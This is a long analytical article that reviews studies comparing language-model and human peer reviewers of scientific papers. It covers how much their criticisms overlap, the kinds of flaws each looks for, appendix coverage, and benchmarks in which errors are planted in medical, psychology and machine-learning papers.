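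Raising GPT-5.4's limit doubled the length of its reviews and increased its coverage by about 16 points, so it had evidently been leaving out criticisms that good human reviewers make. But OpenAIReview wrote four times as many items as the limited agent with the same Claude model, and its coverage was only two points higher. The two systems use different instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that most of OpenAIReview's extra items don't match the human reviewers' best criticisms.

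Newer models did not always agree more with humans. Under the limit of five, coverage of the good human items fell from 32.3% for GPT-5.2 to 26.6% for GPT-5.4, and from 37.7% for Gemini 3.0 Pro to 13.9% for 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus hardly changed between versions 4.5 and 4.7. The newer GPT and Gemini models wrote fewer items, which explains some of the decline, but not all of Gemini's. A model can also become a better reviewer while matching fewer human items, if it replaces them with good criticisms that humans missed.

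### Which criticisms they share

Machine reviewers are more likely to raise the human criticisms that matter most. In Kim and colleagues' study, one machine reviewer covered 36.3% of the fully positive human items, compared with 26.9% of all human items in the same analysis. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the human concerns by seriousness and found a similar pattern.

| Seriousness of the human concern | Number | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-VL |
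|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 514 | 46% | 22% | 26% |
| Recommended | 1,536 | 34% | 23% | 22% |
| Minor | 382 | 12% | 1% | 2% |

A concern counts as essential here if the authors have to address it for their main conclusions to hold. GPT-5.5 judged this from the reviews without seeing the papers, so it may have relied partly on how strongly a reviewer worded a point. The reviewing models' instructions discouraged long lists of generic remarks, which probably reduced their coverage of minor concerns. Only GPT-5 did much better on essential concerns than on recommended ones. For the other two models, the main difference between severity levels is that they rarely mention minor concerns.

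In Liang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 also raised 21.23% of the comments that human reviewers for *Nature*-family journals made in the first quarter of their reviews, where the main points tend to be, and 16.74% of those in the second quarter.

GPT-4 was also more likely to raise a point that several humans had raised.

| Human reviewers who raised the comment | Also raised by GPT-4, *Nature* family | Also raised by GPT-4, ICLR |
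|---|---|---|
| One | 11.39% | 15.39% |
| Two | 20.67% | 26.21% |
| Three or more | 31.67% | 39.33% |

Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 identifies the issues people generally consider important. Whether the table supports that depends on how they counted matches. When three people raise the same point, they word it in three ways, so if matching any one of them was enough, GPT-4 had three chances. With an independent 11.39% chance each time, the expected rates would be 1 − 0.8861² = 21% for two reviewers and 1 − 0.8861³ = 30% for three. The same calculation for ICLR gives 28% and 39%. These rates are so close to the actual results that the extra wordings alone could explain the trend. If GPT-4 had to match one particular wording, the extra wordings couldn't explain the trend, and it would be good evidence that humans and GPT-4 find the same prominent flaws.

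The other results make it likely that at least some of the effect is real. The effect helps when a machine replaces a missing reviewer, because the machine will tend to cover the more serious criticisms first. It helps less when the machine is a second check, because if three people would notice a flaw, the paper's authors will probably hear about it even without the machine. Criticisms that only one person would make are the easiest to lose when that person isn't available, and GPT-4 raised only about one in nine of those on *Nature*-family papers.

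### An uncertain and changing human baseline

All these comparisons depend on how much two human reviewers overlap, and estimates of that overlap differ. Fichtl and colleagues found that one human review at *Nature Communications* covered 14% of the concerns in the others. Kim and colleagues found 25.8%, although most of the papers they studied came from the same journal.

Several differences in method could explain this. Fichtl and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to leave out uncertain matches, while Kim and colleagues' coverage probably includes many false matches. Fichtl and colleagues also selected papers with titles containing terms such as "language model" or "transfer learning", so their sample covers a narrower range of subjects. The gap between the two human baselines is much larger than the length-adjusted gap between humans and machines in either study.

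Fichtl and colleagues also repeated their matching with software that compares the meaning of short texts. Average coverage fell only from 37% to 36%, but the two methods often matched different pairs of criticisms. Their sets of matches agreed by only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average coverage can therefore be stable even when it is unclear which criticisms two reviewers share. A third method, based on shared words, gave coverage of only 13%, because reviewers often describe the same flaw in different words.

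Liang and colleagues and Fichtl and colleagues both found more overlap at ICLR than at *Nature* journals, whether they compared human reviewers with each other or with machines. Reviewers often make the same requests of ICLR papers, while editors at *Nature* journals can combine reviewers with different specialities. In Liang and colleagues' study, overlap between human reviewers was 35.25% at ICLR and 28.58% at *Nature* journals. The difference was much larger in Fichtl and colleagues' newer study, at 27% and 14%. Machine-written reviews at ICLR 2026 may have contributed to the larger difference.

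The overlap between submitted reviews is rising quickly. *Twice-Told Critiques* reports that overlap between reviews from the same stage of the process rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. It also rose from year to year at NeurIPS, ICML and the journals of two publishers, F1000 and PLOS. In 2026, a third ICLR review raised an average of 6.12 problems that the first two had not, compared with 5.46 in 2027.

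Reviews that look machine-written overlap more with each other, but this can explain only part of the increase. In 2026 and 2027, two ICLR reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more if a detector had flagged both as machine-written than if it had flagged neither. If every review had gone from unflagged to flagged in a single year, the average overlap would have risen by 4.5 points, but it rose by 9.3. The detector may have missed many reviews whose criticisms came from a model, which would make the unflagged reviews more alike and the measured difference too small. Reviewers may also have changed how they write for other reasons, such as by listing more points.

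A machine reviewer that matches the human baseline at ICLR 2027 would therefore repeat more of the human reviewers' criticisms than one that matched it in 2023. Liang and colleagues used reviews from before ChatGPT, which are still the cleanest large baseline, but they compared only GPT-4 with them.

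## Which kinds of flaws each reviewer looks for in papers

Most criticisms of a paper have no match in another review, and overlap rates don't show what those criticisms are about. Researchers compare topic profiles to find out whether human and machine reviewers look for different kinds of flaws. A topic profile gives the share of a reviewer's criticisms that fall under each topic, such as novelty, clarity or experiments.

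Researchers can profile the kinds of flaws each reviewer looks for in two ways. They can draw up a list of topics and label each criticism with one of them. The results are easy to interpret, but the list limits what they can find. Alternatively, software can group criticisms with similar meanings, and the researchers then name the groups. This may reveal unexpected topics, but someone still has to choose the number of groups.

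The simplest comparison subtracts one reviewer's percentages from the other's. To summarise all the topics in one number, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of how far each of two distributions lies from the midpoint between them:

JSD(*H*, *M*) = ½ KL(*H* ‖ *Q*) + ½ KL(*M* ‖ *Q*), where *Q* = ½ (*H* + *M*)

*H* and *M* are the human and machine profiles. KL(*H* ‖ *Q*) is the sum over all topics of *H*'s share × log₂(*H*'s share / *Q*'s share). The divergence is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no topic in common.

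Suppose 40% of a human's criticisms concern clarity and 60% concern methods, while a machine's split is 20% and 80%. The midpoint is 30% and 70%. The human's distance from it is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.7) = 0.033, the machine's is 0.037, and the divergence is their average, 0.035. Reviewers can therefore differ noticeably even when the divergence is close to zero, since the machine's share of clarity criticisms here is half the human's.

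Two reviewers can raise the same kinds of flaws in the same proportions, giving a divergence of zero, without finding any of the same flaws. Suppose a human's review says that an experiment used only one dataset and had no control group, while a language model's review lists test data that leaked into the training set and the wrong significance test. All four criticisms concern experiments, so the reviewers' profiles are identical even though none of the criticisms match.

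### Less about clarity, more about reproducibility

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with the human reviewers of 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. The comparison used six topics: novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility and other matters. The models' instructions listed these topics and required a label for each strength and weakness.

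Clarity made up a smaller share of the weaknesses listed by nearly every model than of those listed by human reviewers. The gap was 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 15.0 for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 12 models also criticized the quality of the writing less often than humans did, by 5.3 to 11.8 points. But when listing a paper's strengths, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-9B each mentioned good writing more often than humans did, by about five points.

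Several models shifted their criticism toward reproducibility, by 13.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 11.2 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10.0 for GPT-5-mini. A common complaint was that code or data were missing. GPT-4.1-mini exceeded humans on this complaint by 16.2 points, but GPT-5.4-mini did so by only 1.0 and Gemini 3 Flash not at all, so the difference depends on the model. The instructions may have encouraged the complaint by naming reproducibility as a topic. A model given only the paper can also report code as missing when the authors submitted it separately.

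A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer criticisms, because most of the models' reviews were two to three times as long as the human ones, which averaged 155 words. If a human lists six weaknesses and two concern clarity, clarity makes up 33% of the list. If a model makes the same two complaints in a list of 15, clarity's share is 13%. That gap of 20 points would be about as large as the biggest one Li and colleagues found.

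Most models diverged from human reviewers more on weaknesses than on strengths. One possible reason is that authors state their paper's strengths in the abstract and introduction, while reviewers have to find most of the weaknesses themselves.

### Baselines, computing costs and the point of the paper

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, let software form the groups. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which a third had earned a talk, a third a poster and a third a rejection. The researchers matched the three sets by subject. They then converted every weakness into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compressed these lists, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the weaknesses into 14 groups:

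- missing or weak comparisons with existing methods
- weak theoretical analysis
- broad claims about reasoning or generalisation with too little evidence
- experiments too small to show that a method scales
- unreliable benchmarks, datasets or metrics
- poor writing and presentation
- too little analysis of computing costs
- unjustified choices in reinforcement learning
- missing tests of a method's components and settings
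- weak statistics
- limited practical use
- little novelty compared with related diffusion and flow-based methods
- incomplete security tests
- little methodological novelty and a poorly justified design

Human and model reviewers shared several of the most common complaints, including weak theory, unreliable benchmarks and limited novelty. The clearest differences were that models more often asked for comparisons with existing methods (baselines), while humans more often asked how much computing power a method needs. The models' full prompt, which the paper prints, mentions neither baselines nor computing power, so neither difference comes directly from its wording.

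Some of the 14 groups reflect the papers' topics as much as their flaws. For example, reviewers can criticize reinforcement learning only in papers about it. This affects both humans and models, because they reviewed the same papers. A more serious problem is that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 may have been machine-written. Such reviews would make the human profile look more like the models', so the real differences could be larger than they appear.

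The finding about baselines also fits poorly with some of Li and colleagues' results. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B criticised the choice of evaluations less than humans did, by 14.5 and 10.2 points respectively, and that category seems to include missing comparisons. Those models are older and weaker than the three that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used, which may explain the difference.

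*Beyond Human-Likeness* labels criticisms by level rather than by subject. Lower-level criticisms concern facts and procedures, such as a missing detail or how an experiment was run. Higher-level ones concern a paper's theory, contribution, significance or discussion of its own limits. In reviews of 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025, 45.1% of the weaknesses listed by humans were higher-level, compared with 37.9% of those listed by Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model. The difference held for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers.

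Gemma also assigned the labels, and it agreed with people on 78% of the 150 weaknesses checked. Random labelling errors would make a real gap look smaller, but errors that depend on who wrote the criticism could create a false one, which is a concern because Gemma labelled its own reviews. Most of the study's main differences kept their direction when another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the reviews or assigned the labels, so a false gap is less likely.

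### Similar profiles, different flaws

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five systems designed to review papers, using 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. They sorted the statements that reviewers offered as evidence into four topics. They also pooled the flaws raised by humans and machines, had a language model discard the invalid ones, and measured how many of the remaining critical flaws each reviewer had found.

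| Reviewer | Novelty | Methodology | Experiments | Clarity | Distance from humans | Critical flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11.4% | 48.9% | 30.2% | 9.5% | – | 31.1% |
| Reviewer2 | 8.8% | 54.1% | 29.2% | 7.9% | 0.055 | 64.4% |
| CycleReviewer | 7.3% | 53.1% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 0.089 | 22.3% |
| DeepReview | 6.7% | 57.8% | 28.6% | 6.8% | 0.095 | 34.9% |
| SEA | 6.0% | 57.3% | 24.7% | 12.0% | 0.110 | 19.7% |
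| TreeReview | 13.0% | 42.6% | 18.1% | 26.3% | 0.205 | 24.5% |

The distance in the table is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so TreeReview's 0.205 corresponds to a divergence of only 0.042.

Reviewer2's profile is closest to the humans', but it found about twice as many of the critical flaws (64.4% of the pool on an average paper, against 31.1%). So on an average paper, Reviewer2 found and the humans missed at least a third of the critical flaws in the pool. A pooled list favours the reviewer that contributes most to it. Here that was Reviewer2, so its lead in ability is probably smaller than it looks. Still, two reviewers can clearly divide their attention in nearly the same way and report different flaws.

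How closely a reviewer's profile matches the human one is also a poor guide to how many critical flaws it finds. The profiles of CycleReviewer and DeepReview are about equally far from the human one, but DeepReview found 50% more critical flaws. SEA's profile is much closer to the human one than TreeReview's is, but SEA found fewer critical flaws.

TreeReview, SEA and CycleReviewer all put more weight on clarity than humans did, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite. Part of the conflict may arise because Phan and colleagues counted evidence. Humans gave evidence for only 41.7% of what they wrote about clarity, compared with 63.0% of what they wrote about methodology, so a count of evidence leaves out many of their complaints about clarity. The systems also work differently from a general model with a single prompt. TreeReview, for example, breaks its review into a branching series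 of questions, which partly determine what it comments on.

The mix of flaws also depends on their severity. Clarity accounted for 1.5% of the critical flaws that humans raised and 27.2% of the minor ones. A machine reviewer told to report only serious problems would therefore have a low share of clarity complaints even if it noticed every clumsy sentence. DeepReview's critical flaws had almost the same mix as those raised by humans, with 93.5% about methodology or experiments, compared with 93.1%.

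Reviewers also differed in how readily they accepted a paper's claim to be new. When they commented on novelty, SEA called the work novel 83% of the time, humans 62% and DeepReview 41%. A profile that counts comments on novelty would not show this difference, because it would count praise and criticism together.

### Where in the paper the criticisms come from

Human and model reviewers also differ in which parts of a paper they criticize. Ghosh and colleagues asked four current models to review papers with appendices of at least 15 pages, and then traced each weakness to a section of the paper. Of the models' criticisms, 62% involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% of those that humans wrote for ICLR between 2021 and 2024. All 200 model reviews in the comparison criticized the appendix at least once, while 159 of the 800 human reviews did.

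Ghosh and colleagues also counted criticisms page by page. For humans, they used only reviews that criticised the appendix at least once, because those reviewers were the most likely to have read it. Even these reviewers focused on the first five pages, where authors usually explain the problem, the main idea and the method. Their criticisms became rarer through the appendix and almost disappeared by its end. The models seldom criticised the opening pages. They concentrated on pages 6 and 7, which mostly present results, and still found faults beyond page 30. This fits the finding in *Beyond Human-Likeness* that humans question a paper's contribution and significance more often than models do, since authors argue for those in the opening pages.

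Humans and models also object to different things in an appendix.

| Subject of the appendix-related criticism | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 35.7% | 54.0% |
| Analysis | 13.5% | 25.2% |
| Results | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Presentation | 32.2% | 2.1% |
| Tables and figures | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Many of the human complaints are about the main text. One reviewer objected that a paper referred to its appendix so often that the main text was not self-contained. Language-model reviewers typically compare details in different parts of a paper. One pointed out that an equation in the main text multiplies a term by *T*, while two sections of the appendix give that term a weight of 1.0, and that the paper doesn't explain the difference.

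The figures from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models give a paper's main text more weight than its appendix, although the researchers argue that models weigh every line equally. The main text of a conference paper is usually shorter than ten pages and these appendices had at least 15, so a reviewer that weighed every line equally would find most of its faults in the appendix alone. Only 14.2% of the machine criticisms involved the appendix alone, and 38% didn't involve it at all. More than three quarters of those that involved the appendix also involved the main text, as in the example with the equation, so models seem to use the appendix largely to check the main text. This can be valuable, but Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how many of the criticisms were correct or important.

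The comparison is also biased because the human reviews were of earlier papers, which needed only a ten-page appendix to qualify. The human reviewers may therefore have had less appendix to criticise, but that could hardly explain a sevenfold difference.

### Why the profiles differ

The most obvious explanation is that human reviewers have limited time. A reviewer with several papers to read may never reach page 30, and NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read supplementary material. A model can read the whole file in minutes. None of these studies gave human reviewers more time or asked them to read the appendix closely, so nobody knows how much of the difference would remain under those conditions.

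Researchers have done limited testing of how instructions affect model reviews. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Gemma reviewed 600 of the papers a second time with a prompt that stressed what experts look for, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims.

| Measure | Humans | Gemma, ordinary prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
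| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that guide a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt closed about 40% of the gap in higher-level criticism, but it also made Gemma argue its points at much greater length than humans do and ask fewer questions that would help authors revise. Instructions affect what a model criticises, but asking it to think like an expert doesn't make its criticism match a human's. A prompt that addressed a specific difference might work better. For example, none of these studies tried telling a model that the appendix was optional reading.

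Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the way a model receives the paper matters. They had GPT-6 Astra review 100 papers in four ways: through the ordinary chat website, as a PDF sent directly to the model, as plain text, and through a coding agent. The agent's software cuts the middle out of long documents, so the agent has to request the missing parts. In all four cases, more than half of the weaknesses involved the appendix. The two-sentence prompt only named the conference and asked for a review in its style, so detailed instructions can't have caused the pattern either.

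The share of weaknesses that involved the appendix varied widely between models. With the same procedure, it was less than 30% for GPT-5 and about 60% to 70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer models may be better at connecting distant parts of a long text, or their training may reward specific criticisms that are easy to check. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that language-model reviewers don't necessarily focus on the appendix.

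There is even less evidence about the other differences. Models may complain less about clarity because they can read a badly organised paper with little effort. Researchers could test this by making a paper's writing worse without changing its content, then comparing how many new complaints humans and models make. Human reviewers may ask about computing costs because they have to pay for experiments in their own work, but Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez did not investigate why.

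These explanations may also be limited to machine learning and language processing, because all five studies used papers from conferences in those fields. The studies can't show whether the same differences exist in biology or medicine, where reviewers have other priorities and journals don't all divide papers into a short main text and a long appendix.

Even well-established differences between reviewers reflect what they chose to write, not what they were able to notice. GPT-5.4, for example, raised more of the humans' points once Kim and colleagues let it write a longer list. A human who never mentions an error on page 25 may have skipped the page, or may have seen the error and decided it didn't matter.

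## Tests with errors planted in papers

Planted errors can reveal a flaw that no reviewer reported, which overlap rates and topic profiles can't do. Researchers add a known error to a paper, send the paper to reviewers, and check whether each reviewer reports the error. Medical researchers tested human reviewers this way long before OpenAI's contractors did the same with bugs in code.

Reviewers may notice a planted error and not mention it, but researchers can plant errors so serious that anyone who noticed them should report them. Failing to mention such an error is then stronger evidence that the reviewer missed it than a similar omission in an ordinary review.

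### What human reviewers found in 2008

Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect*, sent three papers about clinical trials to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. One major error was biased randomisation. A trial assigns patients to treatments at random so that the groups are otherwise alike. If doctors can influence who gets the new drug, they may give it to healthier patients, which would make the drug look better than it is.

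On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some had taken a short training course by then, but it made little difference. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that, in what appears to be the same trial, nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

### Fifteen models read the same papers

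In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv in which 15 language models reviewed the 2008 papers. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish press report on the preprint, none of the models had special training in judging medical papers. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

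| Reviewer | Planted errors reported |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers in 2008, average | 27% |
| Weakest model | just over half |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% |

The human figure is slightly lower than Schroter and colleagues' averages for major errors, which work out to 29% to 33%, perhaps because the human figure also includes minor errors.

The team then planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, and the best result rose to 99%. The Russian science magazine N + 1 reports that these papers contained the same 14 types of error as the 2008 set. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded every review against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written it. Both graders and the winning model, Opus 5.5, come from Anthropic, and a grader may more readily accept a related model's wording. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored only two points less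 than Opus 5.5, so any advantage was probably small.

### Whether people had a fair chance

The gap between 27% and 96% is too large to dismiss, but some of it comes from how the two groups worked. The 2008 reviewers were not asked to list every error and did not know that any had been planted. A reviewer who finds that the randomisation was biased has enough reason to recommend rejection, and may stop there and miss many of the 14 errors in the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking.

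Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, though. In the 2008 trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer errors overall. A reviewer who stops because a paper is beyond repair will recommend rejecting it, so those who didn't recommend rejection mostly missed the errors or thought them unimportant.

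Instructions affect how well models find errors, too. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to identify deliberate errors in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. They also cite evidence that people judge each aspect of a paper less well when assessing several at once. A fair test would tell both people and models to list every error, which would probably raise the human score.

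Reporting standards have also changed since 2008. CONSORT, the main standard for clinical trials, lists what a report must include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups. Its publishers updated it in 2010 and 2025. A current model has learned from these later versions, which the reviewers in 2008 could not have read. Human reviewers today might therefore do better on the same papers than the 2008 reviewers did, but the new experiment did not include any.

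The models may also have had an advantage because their training data could include the original papers or discussions of the 2008 trial. To check for this, Rust's team tested the models on the 58 newer papers, most of which appeared after the models' training ended. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the originals. The best score was higher on these papers, so memory probably doesn't explain the results. But the 99% can't be compared directly with the human 27%, which comes from different papers that people read 18 years earlier.

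Journals also rarely rely on one person. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.73³ = 61%, which is more than the weakest model found. Real reviewers would do worse because they tend to find the same errors. For example, biased randomisation was the most frequently reported error in all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers. A typical panel would still find far fewer errors than Opus 5.5, but comparing a model with a panel is a better measure of what journals stand to gain than comparing it with one reviewer.

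The models' scores may also include some lucky hits. They raised problems in unaltered papers as well, including papers from leading medical journals, most often that the conclusions went further than the results. GeekWeek reports that they flagged problems in 14% to 29% of unaltered controls, without explaining exactly what counts as a case. Suppose it means that a review of an unaltered paper contains a given complaint from the answer key that often. Then some complaints count as detections even though the model would have made them anyway. If *c* is the rate in unaltered papers, the share of planted errors that a model really noticed is

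(reported rate − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 29%, Opus 5.5's score falls only from 96% to 94%, but a model that scored 53% would drop to 34%, not far above the human average. The best models would therefore still clearly outscore people, but the weakest might not. The human score might need a similar correction, although people who write short reviews are less likely to hit an error by luck.

### Whether the models caught what people caught

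Neither press report includes separate rates for the 14 types of error or covers whether the models found the errors that people had found. However, the totals leave little doubt that the best model, Opus 5.5, found most of them. For every 100 errors in the 2008 papers, the average human found 27 and Opus 5.5 missed four. Even if all four were among the 27, Opus 5.5 would have found the other 23, or 85%.

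| Model's score | Human-found errors the model must also have found | Most a human could add |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | at least 85% | 4 errors in 100 |
| 86% | at least 48% | 14 errors in 100 |
| 53% | could be none | 27 errors in 100 |

If Opus 5.5 and a human reviewer missed errors independently, the human would add only about one error in 100. For weaker models, the totals are consistent with almost any amount of overlap, and only results for each error could show the actual amount.

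In ordinary peer review, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that a machine reviewer covered only about 27% of a human's criticisms. The two results are compatible because an answer key contains only errors that a careful reader should report, while a human review also contains requests, opinions and minor points that another reader might see and leave out. Machines can therefore find nearly everything on an agreed list of serious errors and still write reviews unlike human ones.

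### One hundred errors in psychology

Clinical trials follow strict procedures, which probably makes it easier for a model to notice when a step has gone wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested a less regulated subject, experimental psychology. Working with Claude, he drew up 62 categories of error, from faulty statistics to conclusions that don't apply beyond the people studied. He then put ten errors into each of ten open-access papers and had the papers reviewed by models from three companies and by two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

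| System | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 51 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 20 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 13 |

Systems that wrote more comments generally caught more errors. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct, so a system with a high score could also have made many false criticisms. GPT-5.5 without reasoning caught 14 more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but made three times as many comments. An author would have to read about 70 GPT-5.5 comments per paper to learn of six or seven planted errors, although some of the other comments may point out real flaws in the original papers.

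All the systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. Refine.ink caught the most errors that the best model had missed, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

Litvak describes the systems' misses as only partly correlated, and the jump from 71 to 93 supports him. But the seven errors that remained also show a limit. If we take the best system from each of the five developers and assume that their misses were independent, we would expect all five to miss about two errors:

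0.29 × 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.70 = 0.02

They missed at least seven, because the full set of systems missed seven. Different models therefore complement each other on most errors, but all of them miss a few.

The benchmark didn't include human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have found those seven errors. Litvak used a model to judge whether a comment matched a planted error and checked only some of its decisions. He also didn't verify all 100 errors by hand, so differences of a few errors between systems mean little.

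### Missing sentences

The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had preregistered the study, which means publicly recording the plan before collecting the data. He also removed their assurance that they had reported every measure, experimental condition and excluded participant. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

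Such errors are hard to find because every remaining sentence can be correct. A reviewer can tell that "the average age was 230" is wrong from that sentence alone, but to notice a missing disclosure, the reviewer has to remember what a paper of this kind should contain and look for it. Litvak points to an earlier test, *AbsenceBench* (2025), in which models were bad at identifying removed passages even when they had both the original and the edited document, whereas his systems had only the edited paper.

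The size of this blind spot is less clear. The models caught nearly everything in Litvak's first set of errors, which contained no deletions subtle enough to challenge them, so he added harder ones. He doesn't say how many of the final 100 were deletions. If half were, seven random misses would all be deletions less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷), but if 80% were, this would happen about 21% of the time. The paper also gives no separate detection rate for deletions, so the systems may have caught many others.

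Models do flag some omissions, and Li and colleagues found that several models flagged missing code or data more often than people did. Reviewers commonly make this complaint, so it appears many times in a model's training data, but reviewers may rarely comment on a missing assurance about unreported measures. If that is why models miss the assurance, a checklist could help by turning each omission into a yes-or-no question, though Litvak did not test one. He thinks a careful human reviewer would certainly have asked about unreported measures, but the 2008 results give reason to doubt that real reviewers are often that careful.

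### Errors that break a paper's main claim

Models scored much lower on FLAWS, a benchmark that Xi and colleagues built in late 2025. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 rewrite passages in papers accepted at ICML 2025 so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. They also filtered out trivial or superficial changes, leaving 713 papers with one planted error each. The model under test ranked the passages most likely to contain an error, and it succeeded if the altered text was among its first three or ten guesses.

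| Model | Found within 3 guesses | Found within 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

A model might find the errors it planted easier to spot. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because Gemini planted 448 of the 713 errors and still came last.

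Models improved during the year spanned by the three experiments, but the tests also differ in difficulty, so the results of 39%, 71% and 96% do not measure improvement alone. FLAWS allowed ten guesses and required the model to point to the right passage, while GPT-5.5 could make about 50 comments on each psychology paper. ICML papers also contain dense mathematics, and their errors do not come from a fixed list of 14 types. Litvak cites a more recent benchmark, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), whose best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. That is close to his own best result, so the 96% may be due in large part to the regularity of clinical trials.

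The people who plant errors also influence the scores by choosing how hard the errors are to find. Litvak discarded his first set because it was too easy for the models. Schroter and colleagues designed theirs for human reviewers, long before any model could read a paper. Models will score lower on a benchmark that was tuned until they failed than on one that nobody adjusted for them.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

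A planted error often conflicts with the rest of the paper. For example, an experimenter might change a trial's methods section to say that patients got the new drug if they arrived on a Monday. If the abstract still says that a computer assigned them at random, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the two passages. Models are good at such comparisons, as Ghosh and colleagues' study of appendices showed. Researchers who make a real mistake usually believe what they wrote, so they repeat it consistently, and a reviewer needs outside knowledge to see it. Planted errors may therefore make models look better than they are, unless the experimenter changes every related passage.

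Tests with real errors avoid this problem. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues (2025) collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and checked them with the papers' authors and human annotators. The best model they tested found only about 21%. Those models are now well over a year old, so the score is weak evidence about current ones. It is also hard to compare with results on planted errors, because peer reviewers had already let most of these errors through. The collection leaves out the easy errors that reviewers caught before publication, just as the natural bugs in OpenAI's tests left out the ones that nobody noticed. We would expect a low score if people and models struggle with the same errors, but also if the models of 2025 were poor at finding any error.

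Real errors are also harder to grade than planted ones. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. As Xi and colleagues point out, the withdrawal notes often don't say exactly what was wrong. Many of the papers had never been peer reviewed, so they may contain other serious errors, and a model gets no credit for reporting them.

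Most real errors are probably smaller than the planted ones. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The count for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 objective errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, including mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. These counts leave out any errors the checker can't detect. If accepted papers contain several errors each, few of those errors can be fatal. A model's success in detecting biased randomisation is weak evidence that it would detect a wrong sign in an equation.

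Some errors aren't visible in the paper. Qazinform describes how Sebastian Pios, a chemist, found wrong boiling points in a reference database more than 75 years old. His model's predictions kept disagreeing with the listed values, so he checked the original publications. A paper that used the wrong values could be consistent, and neither a human nor a machine would find the error by reading it. Reading the paper also wouldn't reveal that the code does something different from what the paper describes. Experimenters who only edit a paper's text can't test whether reviewers catch such errors, although an agent that runs the code might find them.

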